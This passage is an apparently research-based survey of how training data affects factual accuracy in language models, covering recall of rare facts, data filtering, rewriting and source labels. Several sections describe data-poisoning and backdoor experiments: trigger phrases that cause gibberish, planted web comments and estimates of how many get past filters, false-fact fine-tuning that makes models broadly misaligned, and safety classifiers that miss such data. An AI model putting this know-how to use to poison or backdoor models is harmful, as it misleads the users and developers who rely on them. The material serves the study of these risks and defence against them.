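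Hron, Culp and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closer to testing the question directly in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024). They trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters only on facts from a knowledge graph, a database of statements such as a person, the relation "date of birth" and a date. Each fact appeared once per pass through the data. They counted an answer as a hallucination only if it matched nothing in the training data for that subject and relation, so repeating a false statement from the training data didn't count as one.

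On a sample of about 1 per cent of the database, the largest and longest-trained model still made errors on about 5 per cent of the facts it had trained on. Turning off the randomness in its answers cut this to about 1.5 per cent, but the model then gave fewer of the correct answers to questions that had several. On facts missing from the training data, every model had an error rate of at least 50 per cent. The errors on known facts are in addition to any covered by the singleton bound, which assumes an ideal learner that forgets nothing.

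Getting that far took at least 20 passes through the data, when developers at the time usually made one or a few. Further passes also made the models worse on facts they hadn't seen. Adding facts to the training set raised the error rate for a model of fixed size, because it had more to memorise. Even with perfectly clean data, a developer would therefore have to choose between a much larger model and a less reliable one.

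Web text repeats some facts thousands of times and barely mentions others. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, showed that a model was more likely to answer a question correctly when more training documents mentioned both the subject and the answer. They estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on rare facts. Letting a model look up documents reduced its dependence on its training data.

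In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed the same relationship through the training of OLMo-7B, an earlier Allen Institute model. They tested saved versions of the model on 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted the documents in which each fact's subject and object appeared together. In the final version they examined, the correlation between the logarithm of this count and the chance of a correct answer was 0.93. The model reached about 80 per cent accuracy in English after an eighth of the training steps and improved little afterwards.

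They also tried to use the count alone to predict whether the model would recall a fact correctly. For English, the best rule was to predict success at 108 documents or more. This was right 82 per cent of the time, but always predicting success would have been right about 80 per cent of the time. Frequency describes the overall pattern well but is a weaker guide to any single fact. In Catalan, for example, the model correctly recalled 384 facts that fell below the best cut-off, and the researchers attribute most such cases to the model having learned the same facts in English.

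Rarity also lowers accuracy less in some model designs than in others. Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, asked models trained on DCLM-Baseline for the atomic numbers of chemical elements. For the fifth of elements that appear least often in the training data, an ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters got 17 per cent right. The Apple team then added a large bank of extra parameters, sorted by topic, from which the model fetched a small block for each question. With a block about a tenth of the model's size, accuracy rose to 83 per cent. They attribute the ordinary model's poor score to forgetting, because training on unrelated documents keeps changing the parameters that hold a rare fact, whereas the extra parameters change only when the model trains on a document on a similar topic.

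In data filtering, the number of pages that state a fact matters as well as their accuracy. If a filter discards nine of the ten pages about an obscure chemist because they are badly written, it may turn a fact that the model would have learned into a singleton, a fact that appears only once in the training data.

### Training against popular wrong answers

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, tried to correct this imbalance. They argue that factual hallucinations come mainly from models assigning a low probability to true answers and a high probability to false ones, and that noisy data is not the underlying cause. Suppose a corpus contains only true sentences, and "Brand A's shoes are red" appears 1,000 times as often as "Brand B's shoes are blue". A model may learn the shortcut P(colour | shoes) instead of P(colour | brand, shoes), and then describe Brand B's shoes as red.

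The method first finds the wrong answers a model is most likely to give. The researchers give the model a question and list its most probable answers using beam search, a procedure that tracks several likely continuations at once. They remove the correct answer and collect the 20 most common wrong answers for each type of question. They then pick five of these at random and pair each with the correct answer.

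The model trains on the pairs with two objectives. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one, compared with a frozen copy of the original model. The usual next-token objective raises the probability of the right answer directly. Both are used because, when the right answer starts out very improbable, DPO tends to lower the probability of the wrong answer without raising that of the right one. For example, when asked what the Peruvian town of Yungay is the capital of, one model ranked the correct answer, Yungay Province, 29th, with a probability of about 6 in 10^33.

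The table shows the percentage of correct answers on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure subjects.

| Model | Before | Next-token objective only | DPO only | Both (PretrainRL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.1 | 30.0 | 9.7 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3 | 38.5 | 13.1 | 48.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.7 | 13.4 | 15.7 | 50.2 |

A larger model, Qwen3-14B, went from 19.4 to 63.4 per cent with the full method. These are big gains, but the models had trained on PopQA's own facts, with three repetitions of each. The scores therefore show how well the method teaches a model chosen facts, but provide little evidence about facts that weren't chosen.

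For the two Qwen models in the table, more than two-thirds of the improvement came from the next-token objective alone, which is simply more training on correct answers. Lowering the probability of popular falsehoods added another 8 to 10 points. Llama 3 got worse with the next-token objective alone and improved only when the two were combined.

Liu and colleagues report no noticeable decline in other abilities, but in their results for Qwen3-4B, the score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 71.8 to 66.1, and the score on school maths problems fell from 83.6 to 81.0. Scores for general knowledge hardly changed, and those for harder maths improved. Ordinary fine-tuning did far worse, with a BBH score of 4.0.

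They also argue that facts should go in before post-training, when a model is easier to change. The evidence for this is weak, since on PopQA the method added almost as much to the post-trained version of Qwen3-4B (22.5 points) as to the base version (24.6 points).

The experiments never compared clean training text with text that contained errors. They support the claim that models give common answers instead of rare true ones, which fits the work on frequency and recall, but they can't show that false documents matter less than frequency.

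## How much harm do false documents in the training data do?

Even a tiny share of false text in the training data can change what a model writes, and standard tests may not detect the change. In controlled experiments, though, small amounts of false text did modest damage, and in one experiment later training removed most of it. The largest effects came from data with a much higher share of false text than a web crawl is likely to contain.

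Most of these experiments simulate data poisoning, in which someone plants text hoping that a model will train on it. The results are also relevant to honest mistakes, because training processes them the same way.

### Medical misinformation at one part in 100,000

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, trained small models from scratch on The Pile, a public dataset that includes medical research and web pages. They replaced part of the text with AI-written articles that contradicted accepted medical practice. According to the paper's supplement, false articles made up 0.5 or 1 per cent of the training text for models with 1.3 billion parameters, and as little as 0.001 per cent for models with 4 billion. The larger models trained on about 105 billion tokens, so the smallest amount of false text was about a million tokens.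 Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the paper as putting this amount at 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation.

To measure harm, the researchers had each model continue short openings, such as "side effects of" followed by the name of a vaccine. People then read hundreds of the resulting passages and judged whether each was harmful. *Misinformation without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) describes this as a blinded clinical review, meaning the reviewers didn't know which model had written each passage.

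At the smallest dose, harmful content rose by 4.8 per cent. Babatunde Carew, a physician who summarised the study, gives a p-value of 0.038. If the false articles had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about once in 26 tries, so the evidence is fairly weak. According to TechSpot, over 7 per cent of answers at this dose contained incorrect information. The 4.8 is probably a rise in percentage points, because a change from, say, 7 to 7.3 per cent would be hard to detect in a few hundred passages. TechSpot also reports that the poisoned models produced more harmful text on medical subjects that the false articles hadn't targeted.

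The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the seven standard benchmarks Alber and colleagues used, which included questions from medical licensing exams and questions about research abstracts. These tests cover all of medicine, so few questions are likely to involve a poisoned topic, and they ask the model to pick an answer instead of writing one. Models this small probably also score close to chance on licensing questions, so poisoning can't lower those scores much.

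The researchers then built a system to fact-check what the models wrote. GPT-4 breaks a passage into claims with three parts, such as a drug, a relation and a disease. A second program looks for the closest match in a knowledge graph of 416,302 medical relations compiled from PubMed, a database of medical research. If the graph doesn't contain the relation, the claim counts as false. Negative claims need an extra step, because a claim like "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" is true but would otherwise count as false because it isn't in the graph.

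The check caught 91.9 per cent of harmful passages, and 80.3 per cent of the passages it flagged were harmful. Together with the overall accuracy of 78.1 per cent, these figures imply that about 71 per cent of the test passages were harmful and that the check flagged more than half of the harmless ones. The check would be less precise if fewer passages were harmful. If a model wrote seven harmful passages in every hundred, the check would, at the same rates, flag about six of them and about fifty harmless ones. It would probably flag bixonimania, which should not appear in a graph of real diseases, but it would also flag any true relation missing from the graph.

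Alber and colleagues also tried three common fixes: telling the model to keep to evidence-based medicine, supplying it with relevant PubMed abstracts, and training it further on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced harmful output. However, these were base models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and a finished chatbot might make better use of an instruction or an abstract.

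### Does the share matter, or the number?

Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, would take 40,000 articles. The estimate assumes that the share of false text determines the effect. On the same assumption, attacking a dataset the size of FineWeb, with 15 trillion tokens, would take 300,000 articles, so larger training sets would offer some protection.

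*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found no such protection against one kind of attack. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with more clean text for larger models. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into this text, each containing a particular phrase followed by gibberish. The attack succeeded if a model produced gibberish after the phrase but wrote normally without it.

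The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although those 250 made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens. In smaller experiments, a phrase made a model switch from English to German, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened this effect. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether either attack's effect would survive realistic post-training.

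Their result may not carry over to false beliefs. A made-up trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so the model isn't trained on any clean documents where something different follows it. But if some documents claim that a common vaccine is dangerous, the model is also trained on many pages that contradict them. Bixonimania is more like the trigger phrase, because when the first few pages about it appeared, there were no others to contradict them.

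Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied what happens when true and false text compete. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, and in another they followed a consistent false rule for each type of problem.

He then divided the probability a model gave the correct solution by the total it gave that solution and every error the problem could have produced. A model that copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50 per cent. A model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0 per cent against random errors, while smaller models did not favour the correct solution. No model favoured the correct solution over errors from the consistent false rules, and the largest scored 48.8 per cent. An exception was a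 false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, where the score was 55.6 per cent.

Comparing the correct solution with only one wrong solution would have made the models look much better, at 87.4 per cent. If random errors can take ten forms, a model that copies frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 50 per cent and each error about 5 per cent. The correct solution then wins every comparison with a single error, even though the errors together are about as probable.

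These are tiny models and artificial problems, but the pattern suggests that scattered mistakes do less damage than a myth that many pages repeat in the same form. If so, a filter that removed a few popular falsehoods would help more than one that removed half of all errors at random.

### Would planted text reach the model?

Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data. Outsiders have to get theirs past the crawler and the filters. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for text that someone posts in the comment sections of ordinary websites. They found comments on 3.4 per cent of 181,857 crawled pages. They then replaced existing comments with their own in saved copies of the pages, so that nothing false went onto the live web. Dolma 3's text extractor kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and its filters passed 5.5 per cent of the pages that remained.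 The probability that a crawled page could carry a planted comment all the way into the training data is therefore

P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13 per cent.

Comment pages make up 0.13 per cent of pages before filtering, about twice Wikipedia's 0.067 per cent share of the documents in Dolma 3 after filtering. They are also spread over a vast number of sites, whereas Wikipedia is a single site. The comparison probably understates the exposure, because filters discard most pages and the surviving comment pages would make up more than 0.13 per cent of the final data.

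In another respect, the estimate is an upper bound. It assumes that anyone could post on every page where the researchers detected comments, but many sites require an account or block automated posting. Unlike comments, text in online advertisements almost never gets into the training data, because the crawler saves a page before the advertisements load.

To see whether such comments would change a model, Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes from scratch on Dolma 3 web text mixed with small amounts of planted text. The planted text consisted of questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault or Pfizer over Moderna. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a new sentence favouring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Models trained without the planted text did so a little over half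 the time. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to this rate, before and after instruction tuning on example conversations that contained none of it.

| Parameters | 0.001% of tokens, before tuning | 0.001%, after | 0.1% of tokens, before tuning | 0.1%, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +3.1 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
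| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

At the higher dose, instruction tuning removed about 60 per cent of the effect in the smallest model and 86 per cent in the largest. This is encouraging, though the largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than a commercial model. At the lower dose, the effect before tuning grew with model size. The larger models also trained on more text, so 0.001 per cent came to about 26,000 tokens for the smallest and 520,000 for the largest. That fits Souly and colleagues' view that the absolute amount matters.

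The planted sentences were mostly opinions about which company is better, and an opinion may be easier to shift than a well-documented fact. The test also checked only which of two sentences a model assigned the higher probability. A model can pass such a test and still use what it learned from false text.

### From a false answer to a wrong decision

Tian and Rizoiu looked for this gap between answers and decisions. They further trained eight finished models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on text that contained false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. They trained control models on the same text with the true capitals.

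In the direct test, the researchers gave each model the start of a sentence about a country's capital and compared the probabilities it assigned to the true capital and a false one. After training on false information, the models preferred the false city in 95.8 to 100 per cent of cases.

The decision test was a guessing game with a board of eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The model didn't see the board. It answered seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the country's capital was among four named cities, and a simple program picked the city that best fit the answers. The correct answers for any two cities differed on four of the seven questions, so the program could recover from one mistake. Because the program stayed the same, its choice could change only if the model's answers did.

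The table shows four of the eight models.

| Model | Prefers false capital when asked directly | Program picks false capital: true → false training | Program picks true capital: true → false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |

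In the eight models, false training raised the share of games that ended with the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 points. The effect was small partly because the program tolerates mistakes, but it was also limited in single answers. On a question that separated the two capitals, the smallest model gave the answer that fit the false one on 42.4 per cent of boards, compared with 27 to 29 per cent for clean models. It had learned to complete a sentence about the capital with the wrong city, but it used that false fact much less consistently when the question took another form.

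Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but it chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often, so counting only false-capital choices would miss much of the damage. If some answers fit Paris, the true capital, and others fit Berlin, the false one, the best match may be a third city.

#### Why a correct direct answer does not clear a model

With half the dose of false documents, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. An auditor would pass those 15 facts, yet they accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the game's result changed from the true capital to the false one. Two clean models differed in this way on only about three boards.

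The direct test records only which city is more probable, not by how much. For the facts that passed, the false training shrank the true capital's average lead per token from 18.4 to 0.15 on a logarithmic scale, or from about 100 million times as probable as the false one to about 1.2 times. Both results count as a pass, but with the smaller lead a slight change in the question could reverse the answer. In some cases, a model wrote the false capital when answering in its own words, although the true one scored higher.

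Correcting the false statements didn't always repair the models' decisions. In one experiment, false capitals replaced the true ones in the training text, and the researchers then trained the models on the true capitals. The models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4 per cent of direct comparisons, but they ended the game with it only 10.8 per cent of the time, slightly worse than picking a card at random. Clean models given the same extra training reached 88.4 per cent. When the false statements appeared alongside true ones, as they usually would on the web, the poisoned models' accuracy was 88.8 per cent before correction and 82.7 per cent after it. The severe failure may therefore depend on the model having seen only the falsehood before correction. That result comes from three runs of one model.

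#### The arson story

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. In January 2020, during Australia's bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action of various kinds, including 24 charged with deliberately lighting fires.

The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on the false posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, three times each. They then gave each trained model 12 prompts asking for summaries, opinions or briefings about the fires. Ten of the prompts didn't mention arson. The claim that police had arrested people for arson appeared in 15 of 36 answers after training on the false posts, 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. The three runs on false posts varied a lot, with 5, 2 and 8 such answers out of 12.

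Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the original number, 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133 arrests, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the false answers. A follow-up experiment varied the number and the wording separately. Text that contained "arrests for arson" led to false claims of arrests in 58.3 per cent of answers, even when it gave the correct number, 24. Text that described charges never led to such claims, even when it gave the number 183. A fact-checker who confirmed only the number would approve the false claim that police had arrested 24 people for arson.

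Both experiments used heavy doses. The false posts made up 1.76 per cent of the training tokens, well over a thousand times the share in Alber and colleagues' smallest dose. Both also put the false text at the end of training, so no later text could overwrite it. A web crawl would scatter the same posts among trillions of other tokens. Further training can also lower a model's scores even when the text is true. After the capitals training, Qwen3.5-9B scored 4.39 points lower than before on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but only 0.31 points lower than the control model trained on the true capitals, so most of the decline cannot be blamed on the false statements.

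### Training a model against its own beliefs

False training text can also affect behaviour unrelated to its subject. Earlier researchers found that a model trained on harmful material in one narrow area, such as bad medical advice, may become misaligned in other areas too, meaning that it acts against its developers' intentions. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) asked whether wrong answers with no harmful content could have the same effect.

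Researchers trained versions of Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about school maths, trivia, cooking and sports rules, sorted into five levels from slightly wrong to absurd. In trivia, a mild error places the Eiffel Tower in Madrid and an absurd one has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. They then asked the models unrelated questions and counted the misaligned answers. In maths, the share rose from 4 per cent at the mildest level to over 60 per cent at the most extreme, with little loss of general ability. In all four subjects, the less the original model had believed the training answers, the more misaligned the trained models became.

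After the training, the models gave wrong answers when they answered in their own words, but they still assigned more probability to the true answers in multiple-choice questions. By the definitions in *The MASK Benchmark*, their honesty had declined more than their accuracy. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that this conflict causes the wider change in behaviour.

Training data is unlikely to contain many absurd maths answers, so the researchers also tried changing a single fact at a time. They chose 12 recent events whose true outcomes the model clearly believed, and trained it on a false outcome for each, using two sets of answers. For one set, they had told the model to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. For the other, they had described a world in which the false outcome had happened, including its consequences. They removed these instructions before training,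 leaving only the questions and answers.

Both versions taught the model to state the falsehood, but the coherent story produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to estimate from the model's internal activity how strongly it represents a statement as true. The more strongly a model still represented the original fact as true while asserting the false one, the more misaligned it was, which helps explain the difference between the versions. For the first version, the correlation was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another. A developer who measured only misalignment would therefore often prefer the models that had absorbed the falsehood more fully.

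Filters for harmful content flagged very few examples in the false-fact datasets. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2 per cent of any dataset, and GPT-4o, acting as a judge of harm, flagged at most 1.2 per cent. On datasets of openly bad medical and financial advice, the two flagged between 76 and 99 per cent. A third method, which looks for traits such as dishonesty in the model's internal response to the training text, reacted to the falsehoods but couldn't predict which version would do more harm.

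These results concern fine-tuning, the further training of a model that has already firmly learned many claims. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used LoRA, which trains only a small number of added parameters, and tested only Qwen and Gemma models. In pre-training, a false claim may appear before the model has learned the truth, so it may never conflict with earlier learning. Such a conflict could arise more easily in post-training, if the example answers contain errors that contradict what the model has learned. The researchers didn't test training on preferences, so we don't know whether raters who reward a confident falsehood could have the same effect.

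## Does stricter filtering make a model more accurate?

Stricter filtering helps a developer get more out of limited computing power, but there is little direct evidence that it makes a model's statements more accurate. Most experiments measure how well a model predicts text or scores on general multiple-choice tests. Developers can also select text that is dense in knowledge, rewrite documents to teach their facts, or label each document with its source. Of these, rewriting has produced the largest measured gains in factual recall.

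Filtering can improve a model without removing any factual errors from its training data, because most filters check only the form of the text. The usual argument for filtering is that low-quality data produces a worse model. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, attributes hallucinations to low-quality data, which it defines to include factual errors, bad grammar and inconsistent formatting.

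### What filtering improves

A developer who can train on only part of the web has to choose which part. Training on gambling adverts leaves less computing power for training on biology textbooks, and a small model has little room to store both.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) includes a small test of stricter filtering, which kept the 70 per cent of DCLM-Baseline documents that the dataset's own quality classifier scored highest. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on this selection averaged 56.0 per cent on ten tests, compared with 55.7 per cent for one trained on ordinary DCLM-Baseline. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, it scored 37.8, compared with 35.2. TruthfulQA measures something close to factual accuracy, but the gain may be chance because it comes from one training run per model and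 at most 1,000 questions. Training on 50 per cent more of the ordinary data gave the same TruthfulQA score and a higher average of 56.7.

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) found that a quality classifier works only partly by finding web pages that resemble its examples of good text, although developers often assume that this is how it works. They trained models with 350 million parameters on smaller and smaller selections of a web dataset. As the filter became stricter, the models generally did better on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But with most sets of good examples, the models eventually became worse at predicting the examples. In two cases, the strictest filters led to worse predictions than no filter.

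The reason lies in what the classifier calculates. An ideal classifier gives a document x the score

score(x) = P_good(x) / (P_good(x) + P_web(x))

where P_good(x) is the probability of x among the good examples and P_web(x) is its probability in the web data. A page gets a high score if it is much more typical of the examples than of the web. A page that is common in both gets a middling score, so a strict filter drops it even though it resembles many of the examples.

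Using good text as examples for a classifier, then training on what the classifier selects, can work better than training on the good text itself. Nait Saada and colleagues built a set of good text large enough to train on, and a model trained on it scored 50.1 per cent. They then used the same set only as examples for a new classifier, and a model trained on the top 1 per cent of what it selected scored 53.8 per cent. They conclude that these filters mainly make the training data more like the usual tests. Some of the gain may still be real knowledge, since science questions have right answers.

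### When unfiltered text wins

Mohri and colleagues asked whether filtering would still help a developer with almost unlimited computing power. They filtered their random sample of 670 million Common Crawl tokens in five ways, from keeping only English pages to applying the full DCLM recipe. They trained models of different sizes on each version, often with many passes over the same text, and compared the best results.

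Of the six samples, the unfiltered one gave the worst results with little computing power and the best with the most. A model with 15 million parameters seemed unlikely ever to do better when trained on unfiltered text than on text from the four looser filters. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better on unfiltered text than on any filtered version after enough training, and larger models reached that point sooner.

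The strictest filter was at a disadvantage because it left only about 14 million tokens, which a large model can soon memorize. The researchers therefore repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text. Unfiltered text still gave better results when the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

To estimate what would happen with all 240 trillion tokens, they compared unfiltered text with RefinedWeb, the second-strictest filter, on samples of up to 10 billion tokens, using models with up to 7 billion parameters. For a model with 1 billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, three passes over 2 billion tokens and ten passes over 10 billion. For a model with 80 million parameters, unfiltered text never overtook RefinedWeb on the largest sample.

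If these trends hold for the whole crawl, the crossover would come near 10^30 operations. That is about 2,000 times the 5 × 10^26 that Mohri and colleagues give for the largest current training runs, and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so 10^30 operations would be enough to train a model with about 170 trillion parameters on four passes over the crawl. The estimate is very uncertain, because the full crawl is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample they tested. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important wherever computing power is the main constraint.

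Mohri and colleagues mainly measured loss, the average penalty on a model's next-token predictions, on cleaned web pages, FineWeb-Edu and AI-written articles. Loss is a poor guide to factual accuracy because many of the tokens in a sentence depend on grammar and style, so a model can lower its loss without getting more dates right. They found roughly the same trends, with more noise, on three sets of multiple-choice questions, but those tested everyday physical and social reasoning and school science, not obscure facts.

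### Junk text and false text

Mohri and colleagues also added junk to their sample, some of it random strings of letters and some of it real web pages with the words shuffled. After about 11 billion training tokens, a model with 330 million parameters did better with the shuffled pages than without them, except in the most extreme mix, which had eight times as much shuffled text as normal text. A shuffled page can still be useful because related words still appear together, as "France" and "Paris" do when "The capital of France is Paris" is scrambled.

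They expect a sentence like "The capital of France is Copenhagen" to do harm because it looks like ordinary text but completes a normal opening with the wrong answer. A large enough model can learn to treat word salad as a separate kind of text, but a fluent falsehood has no similar cue to set it apart from ordinary text.

The paper's appendix includes a simple model of when a filter helps. It assumes that a language model answers a question according to the share of relevant training text that supports each answer. If p is the share that supports the correct answer before filtering, the share afterwards is

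p / (p + (1 − p) × r)

where r is the fraction of false text that the filter keeps, divided by the fraction of true text that it keeps. Suppose that 90 per cent of the relevant text is correct. A filter that keeps 2 per cent of the true text and 1 per cent of the false text raises the share to about 95 per cent. A filter that keeps 2 per cent of both leaves it at 90, however much it deletes. If the myth is better written than the corrections, and the filter keeps 4 per cent of the false text and 2 per cent of the true, the share falls to about 82 per cent. Filtering therefore improves accuracy only if it removes false text at a higher rate than true text, and strictness alone doesn't ensure that.

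A separate question is how much false text there is to remove. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for keywords from the MMLU knowledge test and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. The table shows the average number of pages of each kind.

| Subject | Support the answer | Refute it | Related, but neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 13.22 |
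| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 10.14 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 11.07 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 14.30 |

Supporting pages outnumber refuting ones by at least 12 to 1, which helps explain why unfiltered text did so little damage. But the researchers call this a very brief study, and they chose subjects with rare keywords. Exam questions also tend to cover settled facts that few people dispute. A similar count for vaccine myths, or for bixonimania in spring 2024, could give a very different ratio. GPT-5 mini may also have missed errors that it had learned itself.

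### Selecting text that is dense in knowledge

A filter can look for facts instead of good prose. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLMs via High-Knowledge Data Selection*, built a list of 5 million "knowledge elements", which are names of concepts, mostly from Wikipedia titles and the keywords of academic papers. A program finds every element in a document and calculates

density d = mentions of elements / tokens in the document

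coverage c = different elements in the document / elements in the whole list

score = d × ln(c + 1)

A 1,000-token article that mentions 40 different elements a total of 60 times has a density of 0.06 and a coverage of 0.000008. With coverage this small, ln(c + 1) is almost equal to c, so the score is close to density times coverage. The researchers chose this formula because, of the nine they tried, it agreed best with people's judgments of which of two texts was more informative.

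They trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters from scratch on 20 billion tokens of English and Chinese text, and continued training Llama 3 8B on 100 billion tokens. The table compares high-scoring text with randomly selected text. CMMLU and C-Eval are Chinese tests similar to MMLU.

| Model and test | Random text (% correct) | High-knowledge text (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion parameters, average of all tests | 32.5 | 35.1 |
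| 1.1 billion parameters, MMLU | 25.5 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 65.9 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, CMMLU | 53.7 | 57.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, C-Eval | 52.5 | 55.2 |

Guessing gives 25 per cent on MMLU, so the small model learned very little of what the test covers. The Llama results are more convincing, especially in Chinese. Selecting the most fluent text, meaning the text another language model could predict most easily, gave the small model an average of 29.4 per cent, which is worse than selecting text at random, so filtering for fluency can evidently discard useful material.

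Duan and colleagues suggest that their method could reduce hallucination, but they didn't measure whether it does. The method's score uses only the names of concepts, so "aspirin relieves headaches" and "aspirin causes headaches" get the same score. A fake medical paper full of real medical terms would also score well.

### Rewriting documents to teach their facts

A model often fails to learn a fact from a document in its training data. Developers usually respond by repeating trusted sources, but *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results from rewriting them. In its method, Active Reading, a language model first generates ways to study a document, such as putting events on a timeline, writing quiz questions or linking a person to related facts. The model then applies each idea to the document separately, and the results become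 training text.

The researchers tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with two sets of questions. SimpleWikiQA contains 3,449 obscure questions with answers in Wikipedia, and FinanceBench covers companies' financial reports. The researchers trained each model on the documents that contained the answers, in one of the forms below, and then tested it without access to those documents.

| Training text | SimpleWikiQA (% correct) | FinanceBench (% correct) |
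|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 10.5 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 17.6 |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading, general version | 63.3 | 26.8 |
| No extra training, but the document supplied with the question | 65.9 | 44.4 |

A version tailored to the expected type of test reached 66.3 per cent on SimpleWikiQA, about the same as when the document was provided. On FinanceBench, which needs more reasoning, providing the document still worked far better. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a larger model trained to follow instructions, scored 90.6 per cent on SimpleWikiQA when given the documents, so even the best recall from training fell well short of what a strong model can achieve with the source.

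The generated questions and answers contained slightly more of the test answers than the Active Reading text did, so coverage can't explain the difference. Lin and colleagues think variety explains it. Active Reading produced less repetitive text about the same document, and scores with Active Reading kept rising up to 4 billion generated words, while scores with paraphrases levelled off early.

These gains are much larger than those from filtering, but they come from documents chosen because they contained the answers. When the researchers trained on 16 times as many articles, still less than 2 per cent of Wikipedia, recall of the original facts fell sharply. When asked who won an engineering award in 2010, one model named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in another year. A higher learning rate and a large share of ordinary pre-training text restored the scores.

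Lin and colleagues then rewrote all 6 million articles into a trillion tokens and trained an 8-billion-parameter model, WikiExpert, on a mix of the rewritten text and ordinary text. Its score on SimpleQA, the full set of obscure questions, rose from 7.3 to 23.5 per cent. It beat Llama 3.1 405B, which is about 50 times its size and scored 17.1. On two sets of more ordinary questions, the gains were only 2.2 and 4.2 points. WikiExpert still answered fewer than a quarter of the obscure questions correctly, although the facts for many of them were in its training text.

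Like other faithful rewriting, Active Reading keeps the source's errors. A model would probably learn those errors better from Active Reading's timelines and quizzes than from the source alone.

### Do models learn which sources to trust?

A developer can also keep doubtful text and tell the model where it came from. Gao and colleagues give the example of web pages about Tim Cook, which include biographies of Apple's chief executive and jokes such as "Tim doesn't cook anymore". Training without labels treats both kinds alike. Their method, metadata conditioning, puts the site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90 per cent of training. The model doesn't have to predict the address. The last 10 per cent of training uses documents without labels, so the finished model works without them.

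After training on 160 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, the labelled model averaged 56.7 per cent on the ten tests, the same as an unlabelled model trained on 240 billion. It scored 38.5 on TruthfulQA, compared with 35.2 for the standard model and 37.8 for the one trained on more data. Labelling therefore did at least as well as the stricter filter without deleting any data, though these results also come from single runs.

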